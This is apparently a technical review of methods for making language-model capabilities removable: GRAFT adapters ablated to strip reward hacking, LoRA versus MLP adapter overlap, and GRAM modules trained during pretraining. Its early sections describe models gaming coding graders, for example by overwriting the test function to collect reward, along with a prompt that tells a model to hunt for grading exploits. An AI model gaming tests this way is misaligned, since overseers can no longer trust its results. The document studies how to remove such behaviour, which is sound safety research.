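The model then attempted each test task in up to 64 turns. A grading program checked whether it had passed, and a second language model, GPT-5.4-nano, judged whether it had cheated. In one version of the test, an added prompt described the model as an authorized tester in an isolated sandbox and instructed it to look for ways to pass the grading without doing the work, and not to solve the task in the intended way.

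| Model, with the prompt to cheat | Tasks hacked |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B without further training | About 30% |
| Trained only on honest transcripts | About 30% |
| Both adapters trained on everything, one ablated | About 80% |
| GRAFT, after ablation | 0% |

GRAFT also matched the model trained only on honest transcripts in the share of tasks it solved correctly. With one attempt at each of 99 tasks, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.7%, based on the type of 90% interval Ward and colleagues use for single attempts. The difference from 30% is much too large to be due to chance in which tasks they tested. It could still be due to chance in training, because they trained each model only once.

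They also compared GRAFT with an inoculation adapter trained only on the labeled hacks, with the unlabeled data as the task data. GRAFT did better, which suggests that it helps to keep updating the forget adapter while the retain adapter learns. But this again compares one training run with another. The inoculation adapter also had to learn hacking from only the labeled tenth of the data, whereas Riché and colleagues could write as many examples of an unwanted trait as they needed.

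Without the prompt to cheat, the differences between methods mostly disappeared. GRAFT's rate of hacking was among the lowest, but only training with no intervention and training on all the data except the labeled hacks exceeded roughly 5%. Training both adapters on everything stayed below that rate and solved more tasks correctly than GRAFT. Ward and colleagues call these results less clear, and 99 tasks are too few to distinguish rates this low.

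The data may also contain a confound. The frontier models produced their hacks after receiving the same prompt that Ward and colleagues later used in the test. Ward and colleagues deleted the prompt from the training transcripts, but *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) points out that the models' written reasoning in the original transcripts still refers to it. Ward and colleagues don't mention removing those references. If the references remained, the labeled and unlabeled hacks shared an obvious marker that the honest transcripts lacked, which would have made hacks easier to separate from honest transcripts than in ordinary training data.

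### Whether refusing to cheat on request is a success

The prompt in this test asked the model to look for exploits in a grading program, a legitimate task that companies do give models. The GRAFT model did not try to find any and solved the tasks honestly, although the prompt had told it to stop and report if it found none. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may not want this behavior, and present the result only as evidence that GRAFT can reduce a propensity.

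The test with the prompt is quite strong evidence of that. Prompts that openly asked for an unwanted trait brought it back after every method Riché and colleagues tested. Asking for the behavior also makes it common enough to measure, whereas it was too rare in the test without the prompt.

The zero hacking rate is harder to interpret as evidence of removal. If removal means ending up with a model like one that never saw the hacking data, the target was about 30%, the rate of the model trained only on honest transcripts. GRAFT's rate was well below that, and below the untrained model's too, so training must have changed the retain adapter to work against hacking. The forget adapter may have made hacking more likely on honest transcripts as well, and training may have adjusted the retain adapter to compensate. Removing the forget adapter would then leave only the adjustment against hacking,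 much as removing f = −3 from the toy model left r = 5.

If this is right, the model might also resist harmless instructions that resemble a request to cheat, such as a request for a quick placeholder instead of a full solution. Testing how well it follows unusual but harmless instructions would help show whether GRAFT removed the tendency to reward hack or added a tendency to resist instructions.

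### Separating the adapters without labels

GRAFT needs a monitor that catches at least some of the cheating. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* (wassname, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes an attempt to do without one. The experiments use a coding environment from *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026). In this environment, Qwen3-4B can earn the reward by overwriting the function that tests its program.

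At first, wassname planned to use a steering vector instead of the monitor. The vector was the average difference between the model's internal vectors for honest and cheating solutions, taken over about 20 pairs. Answers that pointed in this direction would go to the forget adapter. In an early trial, this reduced cheating after ablation from 32.3% to zero, but a vector made from the difference between vampires and werewolves worked just as well.

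The reason was that wassname, to save time, had added four cheating answers from another source to each batch, while all the honest answers came from the model. Almost any meaningful direction could separate the two sources, so the routing did not have to detect cheating. Once the model wrote all the answers, no vector made without labels scored above 0.5 at detecting cheating, on a scale where 1 is perfect and false alarms count more than misses.

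wassname then dropped the routing and relied on the starting weights of two LoRAs. One started out pointing in the cheating direction and the other in the opposite direction, in the hope that each would attract the matching updates. After 30 training steps the model cheated 52.9% of the time with both active. Ablating the LoRA meant to hold the cheating reduced this to 19.5%, a drop of about 63%, and the remaining model solved 17.2% of the problems.

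The control experiment weakens this result. Reversing the two starting directions should have put the cheating into the LoRA that is kept, but the ablated model still cheated only 22% of the time and solved 15% of the problems. With 32 test prompts, this is hard to distinguish from the main result. Much of the drop may come from deleting half of what the model had learned, regardless of which half. wassname thinks the control shows some effect of the direction, calls the outcome a partial success, and asks readers to allow for the small scale of the experiments.

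## Why adapters on shared weights overlap

GRAFT lets both adapters learn from every answer that the monitor doesn't flag. How much each adapter learns from it depends on how the adapters are built. In the simplest case, they learn exactly the same thing.

Take one weight matrix W and give each adapter a full matrix of its own, with no low-rank limit. The developer will keep D₁ and ablate D₂. The layer computes

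h = (W + D₁ + D₂)x,

so the loss depends on D₁ and D₂ only through the sum M = W + D₁ + D₂. Raising an entry of D₁ a little changes M in the same way as raising the matching entry of D₂. Therefore

∂L/∂D₁ = ∂L/∂D₂ = ∂L/∂M.

Ward and colleagues point out this identity, which holds on every example and for any values of the two matrices. If both start at zero, every example that updates both adds the same amount to each, so they stay equal. Adam doesn't change this, because equal gradients produce equal running averages. Ablating D₂ then removes half of what was learned, as in the toy model where r and f each ended at 1.

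Masks change the result only for the examples they cover. Suppose the updates from unflagged examples add up to U in each matrix, and the updates from flagged examples, which go only to D₂, add up to F. Then D₁ = U and D₂ = U + F. Ablating D₂ removes all of F but leaves half of what the model learned from the unflagged examples, whether that was arithmetic or a kind of cheating that the monitor missed.

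The split stays even whatever D₂ has already learned. Training on flagged answers may shrink the gradient on similar unflagged ones, but D₁ still gets half of the update. Two free matrices therefore can't produce absorption, in which unlabeled examples mostly update the parameters that labeled examples have already specialized.

### From free matrices to LoRA

With two LoRAs, the sum is M = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Let G be ∂L/∂M, the gradient that W would get if it weren't frozen. By the chain rule,

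∂L/∂Bᵢ = G Aᵢᵀ and ∂L/∂Aᵢ = Bᵢᵀ G.

If both adapters use the same A, then B₁ and B₂ get the same gradient, GAᵀ. They behave like two free matrices again, except that they can respond only to the r input directions that A preserves. LoRA initializes every B to zero, so only masking or freezing can make B₁ and B₂ differ.

Different A matrices can give B₁ and B₂ different gradients, but this doesn't always separate the behaviors. For example, a small model could have two input numbers, one output number and W = (0, 0). An honest example has the input (1, 0), a cheating example has the input (0, 1), and both have a target of 1. The A matrices are frozen, and adapter 2 will be ablated.

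Suppose A₁ = (1, 0) and A₂ = (0, 1). At the start, the honest example has G = (−1, 0), so the gradient is −1 for B₁ and 0 for B₂, and only the retain adapter learns from it. The cheating example has G = (0, −1), so only the forget adapter learns from it. Ablating the forget adapter then removes the cheating and keeps the honest behavior, even though nobody labeled the examples.

Now suppose A₁ = (1, 1) and A₂ = (1, −1), which are also orthogonal. The output is B₁ + B₂ on the honest example and B₁ − B₂ on the cheating one, so fitting both requires B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0. The retain adapter then produces the whole output on both examples, and ablating the other adapter removes nothing. Masking the cheating example from the retain adapter doesn't help, because the honest example still raises B₁ and A₁ maps both inputs to the same number.

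The table also includes a shared A that passes both input numbers through unchanged. The ideal outputs after ablation are 1 on the honest example and 0 on the cheating one.

| A matrices | Cheating example masked from retain adapter? | Honest output after ablation | Cheating output after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | No | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shared | Yes | 0.5 | 0 |
| Orthogonal: (1, 0) and (0, 1) | No | 1 | 0 |
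| Orthogonal: (1, 1) and (1, −1) | No | 1 | 1 |
| Orthogonal: (1, 1) and (1, −1) | Yes | 1 | 1 |

Orthogonal A matrices therefore help only when each behavior's examples lie along the directions of its own A. Ordinary LoRA starts each A at random, which doesn't produce this alignment. On a layer with 4096 inputs, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 1/64, so two A matrices begin almost orthogonal. But each random A of rank 16 still captures, on average, 16/4096 or 0.4% of the squared length of any input, so both adapters learn from every example.

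The inputs also resemble each other, which makes it harder for two LoRAs to specialize in different inputs. *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) measured how LoRAs change a model's internal vectors on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks. The average cosine similarity between the change for a single input and the mean change over all inputs was 0.91. For LoRAs with random weights, the average was 0.84, so much of this uniformity must come from the model and its inputs, not from what the LoRAs learned.

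Training can also pull the two A matrices toward the same directions. On the first step Bᵢ is zero, so Aᵢ gets no gradient, and Bᵢ moves to −ηGAᵢᵀ. If the next example has the same G, then Aᵢ changes to

Aᵢ + η² AᵢGᵀG.

The matrix GᵀG is the same for both adapters and stretches each A along the input directions with the largest gradients, so two A matrices that began nearly orthogonal become more alike. This analysis covers only two steps of plain gradient descent, but it agrees with Ward and colleagues, who expect a weaker version of the free-matrix effect to accumulate even at low rank.

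Some evidence suggests that the data has this kind of pull. Gröger and colleagues trained LoRAs and a much simpler adapter, which they call a shift adapter, on the same tasks. A shift adapter adds a single learned vector at each layer, the same for every input. Although the two were trained separately, their average changes had a cosine similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.06 for a random LoRA. In wassname's small experiment, swapping the starting directions of the two LoRAs made little difference to how much cheating remained after ablation.

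### Why extra neurons behave differently

An MLP adapter's output weights have a gradient of the same form as LoRA's B. If δ is the gradient at the layer's output, then G = δxᵀ on a single token, and the gradients are

δ(Aᵢx)ᵀ for LoRA's Bᵢ, and δhᵢ(x)ᵀ for the MLP adapter's output weights,

where hᵢ(x) is the list of outputs from adapter i's hidden neurons. Two MLP adapters with identical weights would get identical gradients and never separate. They normally start with different random input weights, however, and the nonlinear step can make a neuron nearly inactive on some inputs.

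In the two-number example, suppose the retain adapter has one neuron with input weights (1, −1), the forget adapter has one with (−1, 1), and both neurons replace negative results with zero. The honest input (1, 0) produces 1 in the retain neuron and 0 in the forget neuron, and the cheating input does the reverse. Each output weight therefore learns from only one of the examples, and ablation works perfectly. Two LoRAs with these input weights couldn't fit the data, because without the nonlinear step their output on the cheating example is always the negative of their output on the honest one.

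These weights were chosen so that the two adapters would specialize. A neuron with input weights (1, 1) is active on both examples, so training on either one changes its output weight. Extra neurons therefore let two adapters specialize but don't guarantee that they will.

Ward and colleagues report that LoRAs localized behavior less well than MLP adapters. They give no figures, and they offer the gradient argument as a conjecture about the reason. Their other observations don't clearly support it. In exploratory runs in their toy environments, gradient sizes did not differ strongly between the retain and forget adapters. If the forget adapter were taking over most of the learning from answers with undetected cheating, its gradients on those answers should have been noticeably larger.

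Roland and colleagues found that how well a model kept and lost capabilities depended on how its adapters were trained, but hardly on whether they were LoRAs or small MLPs. They tested both types on models of 100 million parameters, with the same number of adapter parameters per subject, either fine-tuning the adapters on a frozen base or building them in during pretraining.

The two findings may be compatible. Ward and colleagues' argument is about examples that train two removable parts at once, but Roland and colleagues' experiment had none of these, and every example was labeled. During pretraining in that experiment, however, the shared part of the model learned from about half of the restricted batches alongside the removable part. If LoRAs were much more prone to overlap than MLP adapters, some sign of it should have appeared there. A direct test would train pairs of LoRAs and pairs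 of MLP adapters of equal size on the same partly labeled data, then compare what remains after ablation. Until someone does this, MLP adapters are the safer choice when unlabeled examples will update both adapters, since the two types require similar resources.

### Sharing a basis, or keeping bases apart

Several LoRA variants deliberately share some matrices between adapters or keep them orthogonal, mostly to save memory or to stop tasks from interfering with each other. Interference means that one adapter disturbs another while both are active, which is a different problem from whether deleting an adapter removes its capability.

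The access-control system of Fleshman and Van Durme uses one random, frozen A for all datasets and a separate B for each. Sharing A does no harm to removal there, because each B trains with the others inactive. Identical gradients cause overlap only when adapters learn from the same examples. Interference is more of a concern. Adding ten such adapters gives

W + (B₁ + B₂ + … + B₁₀)A,

which is W plus a single LoRA of the original rank. All ten tasks have to use the same r input directions, whereas ten adapters with separate A matrices could use up to 10r.

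Fleshman and Van Durme tested this kind of combination on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training one adapter on 1,000 examples from each of ten language datasets. Applying the average of all ten adapters to every input retained 67.5% of the accuracy achieved with the right adapter alone, while choosing one adapter by the length of its output retained 93.5%. The loss from averaging varied widely by task. Classifying the sentiment of movie reviews stayed at 94%, but sorting news stories by topic fell to 16%.

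They attribute the poor results of averaging to interference between parameters. But averaging also reduces the right adapter to a tenth of its strength, so dilution could also explain the results. Their measurements of output length are a clearer sign of overlap. With a shared A, the adapter trained on one topic-classification dataset produced the longest average output on all ten datasets, until they rescaled the lengths. Adapters with their own A matrices didn't have this problem.

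VeRA (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2023) shares even more. Both A and B are random, frozen and common to all adapted layers, and training changes only two vectors of scaling factors, b and d:

h = Wx + Λ_b B Λ_d A x,

where Λ turns a vector into a diagonal matrix. The purpose was to reduce the number of trainable parameters. A developer could store one pair of vectors per layer for each subject, and if each pair trained alone, deleting it would restore the base model. But two VeRA adapters that used the same A and B, started from the same values and trained together without masks would get identical gradients for all their parameters and would remain copies of each other. The VeRA experiments measured task performance, not removal or interference between subjects.

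In *Queryable LoRA*, Vaidya, Ho and colleagues (2026) let the model choose from a common stock of small matrices, which they call atoms. Each atom C_m is only r by r and sits between A and B. For each input, a router gives a few atoms the weights p_m, and the update becomes

ΔW = (α/r) · B(I + gS)A, with S = Σ p_m C_m,

where α/r is LoRA's usual scaling constant and g is a learned number between 0 and 1. Different layers and inputs can use the same atoms.

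At each layer, the gradient for a chosen atom is p_m times BᵀGAᵀ, apart from constants. Atoms that the router chooses together therefore get the same gradient, scaled by their weights, and atoms it doesn't choose get none from that example. The router could isolate a subject by always sending it to atoms used for nothing else, but Vaidya and colleagues don't require this. Deleting every atom wouldn't undo the training either, because it leaves BA, an ordinary LoRA trained on all the data.

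Their tests measure accuracy but don't examine removal. On Dropwave, a synthetic function with a rippled surface, the method had a test error of 2.2, compared with 64.5 for LoRA. On Rastrigin, another synthetic function, its error was 99.7, about the same as LoRA's 98.8. Vaidya and colleagues suggest that choosing atoms helps most when different regions of the input need different corrections.

O-LoRA, which Wang, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (2023), takes the opposite approach to sharing. It is designed for models that learn one task after another. Each task gets a new LoRA while the earlier ones stay frozen, and a penalty pushes the new A matrix to be orthogonal to the earlier A matrices. This protects earlier tasks from interference, and the experiments measured how well the model still performed them after learning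 the last task.

Adapters can do well on that test even when the tasks can't be removed separately. The small example with A₁ = (1, 1) and A₂ = (1, −1) shows that orthogonal adapters can hold the wrong behaviors. Training order also causes a problem, because earlier adapters stay active while a later one trains, and the later one learns only what they don't already supply. If the adapter for task 1 supplies something that task 2 also needs, deleting that adapter will make the model worse at task 2.

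### What happens when several adapters are active

A customer may need two restricted subjects at once, such as virology and cybersecurity. With four removable parts, a developer could in principle offer 16 combinations from one model. Roland and colleagues tested whether combining parts works for LoRAs trained separately on a frozen base, and for modules trained together with the rest of the model during pretraining. They scored each model by its compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training run needed to reach the same loss.

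The jointly trained modules predicted virology text equally well with only the virology module active and with all four active. The LoRAs did worse in every category when all four were active. The difference was surprising, because neither the modules nor the LoRAs had trained with all four active. Switching off all the LoRAs still restores the base model exactly, so their worse results don't mean they failed to isolate their subjects.

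Roland and colleagues say they can't clearly explain why the modules combine better than the adapters. The modules were MLPs trained jointly and the adapters were LoRAs trained separately, so the comparison doesn't show whether the architecture or the training made the difference. They also found that MLPs and LoRAs perform about equally, but that test covered keeping and removing capabilities, not combining them.

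Separately trained adapters may overlap because they all learn the same general correction. Three of the four restricted datasets consist largely of scientific papers, and half of each adapter's training batches came from the same core data. If the frozen base needs a small shift to predict scientific prose well, three LoRAs may each learn that shift. Each LoRA then works alone, but using all three together applies the shift three times. In the jointly trained model, the shared weights also learn from some of the restricted data, so they could learn the shift once for all the modules.

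Measurements by Gröger and colleagues suggest that applying a correction three times would matter. They trained shift adapters for nine behaviors on 18 models, then made the learned vectors longer or shorter. The models kept at least 90% of the improvement when the length was between 0.80 and 1.34 times the trained length, but only half of it at 1.86 times. For four traits, such as answering in a given language or format, turning the vector 26° toward another trait's vector also lost half of the improvement. LoRAs for whole subjects could behave differently, so these results make the explanation plausible but don't confirm it.

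A developer could test whether the LoRAs' outputs share a common part by measuring each LoRA's average output on ordinary text. If these averages point in the same direction, subtracting the common part from all but one of the LoRAs should restore some of the lost performance.

### Splitting an adapter after training

If a developer has already trained a single adapter on mixed data, it would be useful to divide it afterward and delete only the unwanted part. Gröger and colleagues show one way of dividing a LoRA. If z is the vector entering an adapted layer, and μ is its average over many inputs, then

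ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ).

The term ΔWμ is the same for every input, while the other term varies with the input. LoRAs of rank 8 were trained on 18 models, and each model was then run with only the constant term or only the varying term. The table shows how much of the LoRA's improvement remained in each case.

| What the LoRA learned | Constant part only | Varying part only |
|---|---|---|
| 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks | 85% | 61% |
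| 4 traits, such as a language or persona | 88% | 33% |
| 3 transformations, such as returning the last word | 92% | 57% |
| 2 invented rules, a cipher and a lookup table | 74% | 26% |

On the reasoning and knowledge tasks, the two parts overlap so much that deleting either leaves most of the improvement. Two other ways of removing the constant part leave even more of it, 84% and 75%. The division works better for traits, where deleting the constant part removes about two thirds of the improvement.

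But this method doesn't separate one capability from another, because all inputs to a task share the constant part. In the dataset of reckless sports advice in French, nearly every answer contains both the wanted trait (French) and the unwanted one (recklessness). A LoRA trained on it would probably store both mostly in the constant part, so deleting that part would remove the French too.

The results also suggest that deleting a whole adapter may not remove a capability. Across the 17 tasks, shift adapters averaged 74.6% accuracy, rank-8 LoRAs 74.5% and the base models 62.0%. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the shift adapter had about 40,000 parameters and the LoRA 9.2 million. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the base models already had the abilities and needed only a constant push to use them. If so, deleting such an adapter removes the push and leaves the ability.

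Success with a constant vector doesn't prove that the base model already had the ability. Shift adapters learned the invented cipher and lookup table about as well as LoRAs did, and no base model could have known those rules, so a constant vector can evidently store some new information. The researchers therefore count an ability as already present only if the vector also works on inputs that were not in its training data.

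The contrast is clearer in unfinished models. Early in the pretraining of OLMo-2-7B, after 9 billion tokens, a LoRA could teach the model to produce at least 40 of 42 writing systems, such as Thai script, while a shift adapter managed only 7 or 8. The LoRA's constant part alone produced none at that stage, but 37 to 40 after 105 billion tokens. So when the base model lacked the skill, the LoRA depended on the part that varies with the input. Before relying on deletion, a developer could quickly check whether the constant part of an adapter is enough on new inputs. If it is, the base model may well have the capability already.

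Work on emergent misalignment comes closer to dividing an adapter by what its parts do. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues made Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct broadly harmful with just nine rank-1 LoRAs. A rank-1 adapter changes its layer's output along only one direction, so researchers can study its contribution separately. Six of the nine contributed to harmful answers in general, and two mainly to harmful answers on the subject of the training data.

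They also found a direction representing misalignment in one model's internal vectors, and removing it reduced harmful behavior in models fine-tuned on other datasets and with larger LoRAs. Different adapters had therefore learned much the same thing, which may help explain why an inoculation adapter trained on one source of harmful text works on another. But all the training data was harmful advice, so the experiment doesn't show whether a wanted skill learned from the same examples would have ended up in different adapters from the harmful trait.

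## Modules built in during pretraining, compared with adapters

Dividing a finished adapter works poorly because training has already mixed its contents. Roland and colleagues set up the division before the first step of pretraining. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), starts with a randomly initialized Transformer and adds one small MLP module per restricted subject to the feed-forward part of every block. These modules have the same form as MLP adapters, but they train together with the rest of the network instead of joining it afterward. The layer computes

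h_out = Σᵢ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in),

where h_in is the vector entering the layer, E₁ is the large core MLP, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each switch mᵢ is 1 or 0, and m₁ is always 1. In a mixture-of-experts model, a trained router sets switches like these for every token. GRAM has no router. The label on the data sets the switches during training, and the user's permissions set them afterward. Attention, embeddings and all other shared weights count as part of the core. (An earlier abstract by Roland and colleagues calls the method GR-MoE, for gradient-routed mixture-of-experts.)

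On a batch of virology text, the core and the virology module are both active, and the module always learns. The core learns from the batch with probability p_as and is otherwise frozen. On a batch of general text, the core always learns, and with probability p_cr a randomly chosen module is also active and learns. A third setting, p_af, controls how often training draws on each restricted dataset. Because total compute is fixed, drawing on restricted data more often leaves less compute for general text.

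### The compute ratio

To calculate compute ratios, Roland and colleagues train a baseline on all the data, measure its loss on each subject about 100 times along the way, and fit the curve

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α),

where s is the number of training steps. Solving for s turns any loss ℓ into a number of steps, (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀. A model's compute ratio is the number of steps for its own loss divided by the number for the baseline's final loss.

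Suppose the fitted curve is 10·s^(−0.1) and the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, ending at a loss of 3.98. A model with a loss of 4.27 does as well as the baseline did after 5,000 steps, so its compute ratio is 0.5. A model with a loss of 4.02 has a ratio of 0.9. Losses fall slowly late in training, so a 7% increase in loss is enough to halve the ratio here. A ratio above 1 is possible because the fitted curve continues below the baseline's final loss.

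A perfect removal would reduce the ratio on the removed subject to 0, but even models trained on filtered data stay well above 0, because general text helps with every subject.

### What each setting trades away

Roland and colleagues varied the two probabilities in small models trained on SimpleStories, a collection of about 2 million children's stories written by a language model, each labeled with one of 48 topics. The table gives compute ratios as one probability rises from 0 to 1 and the other stays at a moderate value.

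| Setting raised from 0 to 1 | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| p_as: the core learns from restricted stories | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.88 → 1.04 | 0.69 → 0.89 |
| p_cr: a random module is active on general stories | 0.98 → 0.79 (all modules ablated) | 1.05 → 0.92 | 0.77 → 0.71 |

Letting the core learn from restricted stories improves everything, including the topics that ablation is supposed to remove.

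The second probability determines whether the core works better alone or with a module active. At 0, the ablated model scores 0.98 on general stories, but switching on a module lowers this to 0.87 because no module was trained on general stories. At 1, some module is always active during training, so the core comes to depend on it, and the ablated model's score drops to 0.79. Between 0.4 and 0.8, the model scores about 0.93 with or without an active module.

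Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, ran into both problems with a stricter scheme. Stories repeated in the data updated only one group of neurons, and all other stories updated only a second, general group. The model learned more slowly than an ordinary one because the general neurons got nothing from the repeated stories. Deleting the neurons trained on repeated stories also damaged the model, and the damage grew with training. This happened because a neuron that is active in the forward pass affects what the other neurons learn, even if they never receive a gradient from the examples that update it. The same effect made r = 5 and f = −3 a bad solution in the toy model. GRAM avoids the worst of both problems by sometimes updating the core on restricted text and often running the core alone.

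### SimpleStories

For the main comparison, Roland and colleagues restricted the first four topics in alphabetical order: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. The models had 26 million parameters. GRAM's core MLP was 1,856 neurons wide and each module added 192, so with one module on, GRAM had the same width as the baseline, 2,048 neurons. The researchers set p_as to 0.3 and p_cr to 0.5.

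The experiment compared GRAM with five other methods. Data filtering trains a separate model for each of five profiles, which are the general stories alone and the general stories with each of the four topics. Two branching methods train a base on general stories and then fine-tune it on each topic, one using a LoRA and the other a full copy of the model. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible on the removed topics. The fifth method is DEMix. The scores are averages over the five profiles and three training runs.

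| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| LoRA branches | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Full fine-tuned branches | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

GRAM comes within 0.02 of filtering in every column. The LoRA branches appear to remove more, but they are also worse at general stories, because part of their compute went to training the branches. Dividing the score on removed topics by the score on general stories gives between 0.81 and 0.83 for filtering, GRAM and both kinds of branch, so I wouldn't conclude that any of them removes a topic more thoroughly.

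The effect is visible in the stories. Roland and colleagues gave the models an opening in which a boy named Samuel wakes to a strange whirring sound. GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien in the yard when the alien module was on, and with Samuel finding tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

The method also worked with more topics. Roland and colleagues raised the number from 4 to 20 while keeping the restricted stories at 20% of the training data. Scores stayed at about 0.88 on general stories and about 0.9 on the topics that were kept. Removal became slightly less complete, with scores of 0.65 to 0.74 on removed topics, probably because each module had fewer stories to learn from.

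### Why GRAM keeps a shared core

DEMix did badly here, although it had worked well in its original setting. *DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) replaced every feed-forward layer with eight full-size ones, called experts, one for each domain, such as legal opinions, medical papers or Reddit comments. The domains shared only attention and the other non-feed-forward weights. The smallest domain had 700 million words of training text, enough for an expert to learn ordinary English on its own.

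Gururangan and colleagues tested removal in their smallest model by switching off one domain's expert at a time and predicting that domain's text with a weighted mixture of the others. Average perplexity rose from 18.2 to 28.5, compared with 30.6 for a model retrained without the domain. On legal text it rose from 8.9 to 20.9, compared with 22.7 after retraining. On news and general web text, perplexity was higher after removal than after retraining. They concluded that each expert held most of what was specific to its domain, but warned that removing an expert doesn't guarantee that everything learned from its domain is gone, because the shared attention and embedding weights had trained on every domain. The same caution applies to GRAM whenever p_as is above 0.

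Roland and colleagues attribute DEMix's poor results on SimpleStories to the lack of a shared core, since each expert had to learn basic English from its own stories. This explanation fits the score of 0.18 on the restricted topics, each a small part of the data, better than the 0.25 on general stories, which were most of it.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The comparison at 800 million parameters used the data from the LoRA recipe, about 16 billion tokens of general text and 40 million for each restricted subject. GRAM's modules were a tenth as wide as the core MLP, which made them as large as the LoRAs. Training used a p_as of 0.5 and a p_cr of 0.2, and sampled each restricted set three times as often as its size would suggest, or four times for Lisp.

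| Method | When restricted text comes in | Training compute | Parameters stored for five profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Throughout, one subject per model | 5 times the baseline | 5 times |
| Full fine-tuned branches | After general training | Same as the baseline | 5 times |
| LoRA branches | After general training | Same as the baseline | About 1.25 times |
| GRAM | Throughout, all subjects in one model | Same as the baseline | About 1.25 times |

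All four methods had roughly equal compute ratios on general text, the subjects kept and the subjects removed, and the filtered models averaged 0.99 on general text. With the virology part turned on, GRAM scored about 0.98 on virology and the LoRA about 0.95. MaxEnt did worst, and further training restored most of what it had removed.

Roland and colleagues report in their summary that GRAM and the LoRAs both outperformed filtering on the subjects that were kept. They suggest that GRAM benefits from training on all four subjects, since each may help with the others. This can't explain the LoRAs' results, because each LoRA trained on a single restricted subject. GRAM's extra passes over the restricted data are a simpler explanation for its lead over filtering.

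Removing a module mainly affected words related to its subject. In a sentence about herpes, ablating the virology module raised the loss mostly on terms such as "latency" and "viral", and hardly at all on ordinary words. In a sentence about nuclear fission, the affected terms included "fission" and "scission". Roland and colleagues chose these sentences to illustrate the effect, so they don't show how consistent it is.

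A developer can also turn a module partly on. Multiplying its output by a number t between 0 and 1 gives

h_out = core(x) + t·module(x).

As t increased, the score on the module's subject rose steadily from its ablated level to about 1, while the score on general text stayed at about 1. The LoRAs behaved the same way. A partial setting could suit a user who needs some help with a subject but not the model's full ability, though the tests measured only loss, not which tasks the model can do at each setting.

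The similarity of the four results is a little surprising, given how much the procedures differ. Two of them introduce the restricted subject only after general training, which in other work has made models worse at what they learned earlier. Roland and colleagues suspect that the order of training mattered little because the restricted data was only 1% of the total. A LoRA can also run out of capacity when there is a lot to learn, but a single pass over a small dataset is unlikely to show this.

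### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, so the general text ranged from about 1 billion tokens for the smallest model to 99.4 billion for the largest. The restricted data was always 1% the size of the general data, and each module or LoRA was always 10% of the size of the baseline's MLP layers. To save compute, they trained only one filtered model at each size, on general text and virology, and compared it with GRAM and the LoRAs in the same configuration.

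At every size, GRAM and the LoRAs scored close to the filtered model. Scores on general text and virology stayed near the baseline's, while scores on the three removed subjects fell as model size increased. The scores for models below 2 billion parameters are averages over three runs. At 2 and 5 billion, each method was run only once, so the variation between runs can't be estimated.

GRAM's virology score at 5 billion parameters is anomalously high, which Roland and colleagues trace to a change in how they computed updates. A large batch doesn't fit in memory all at once, so the program processes it in pieces and adds up the gradients before each update. Their original code for this weakened the modules' learning, apparently by mixing in gradients from general text, so they drew on the restricted data more often to compensate. At 5 billion parameters they switched to code that sets which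 parameters learn from each piece, but they kept the extra restricted data, so the module learned more than they intended.

A test at 200 million parameters supports this explanation. Without extra restricted data, the new code raised GRAM's score on the kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and left its score on the removed subjects at about 0.7. For the 5-billion-parameter model, though, Roland and colleagues plot their guess at the correct value instead of the result of a corrected run. The smaller models' close match with filtering on virology is also less impressive, because the researchers had adjusted the amount of restricted data partly to achieve that match.

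The 200-million test slightly favors LoRA. With the original code, GRAM and the LoRAs did about equally well on general text (0.94 and 0.95), but the removed subjects scored 0.70 with GRAM and 0.61 with the LoRAs. One would expect this if GRAM's core retains something from the restricted batches it learns from. However, each method was run only once, and the 800-million results show no such gap.

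A larger model can have a lower compute ratio and still be better at the removed subject, because each ratio compares a model with a baseline of its own size, and larger baselines perform better. Suppose a small baseline's loss after s training steps is 10·s^(−0.1) and a large one's is 9·s^(−0.1), and they train for 10,000 and 40,000 steps respectively. If removal leaves the small model with a ratio of 0.8 on virology, its loss is 4.07. If removal leaves the large model with a ratio of 0.4, its loss is 3.42, and it typically gives the correct next token almost twice the probability that the small model does.

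Roland and colleagues confirm that their larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The falling ratio shows that a large model loses more of what it could have learned when restricted data is withheld. A developer who wants to know whether the public version could help someone make a weapon needs to measure what that version can do.

### One source among millions

GRAM needs a separate module for each subject, which is manageable for twenty subjects but not for millions of documents whose owners might each ask for removal. Even with only a million parameters per adapter, giving each of six million documents its own adapter would take six trillion parameters. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes models, called NULLs, in which all sources share one pool of neurons and each source has its own combination of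 them.

The main experiment used a model of 1 billion parameters trained on Wikipedia, with each of about 6 million articles treated as a source. Every feed-forward layer had a backbone of 500 neurons, active on all text, and 8,000 other neurons called sinks. Each article's title seeds a random number generator that picks 100 sinks, and these are the only sinks active when the model trains on that article. Two articles share 1.25 sinks on average, and each sink serves about 75,000 articles.

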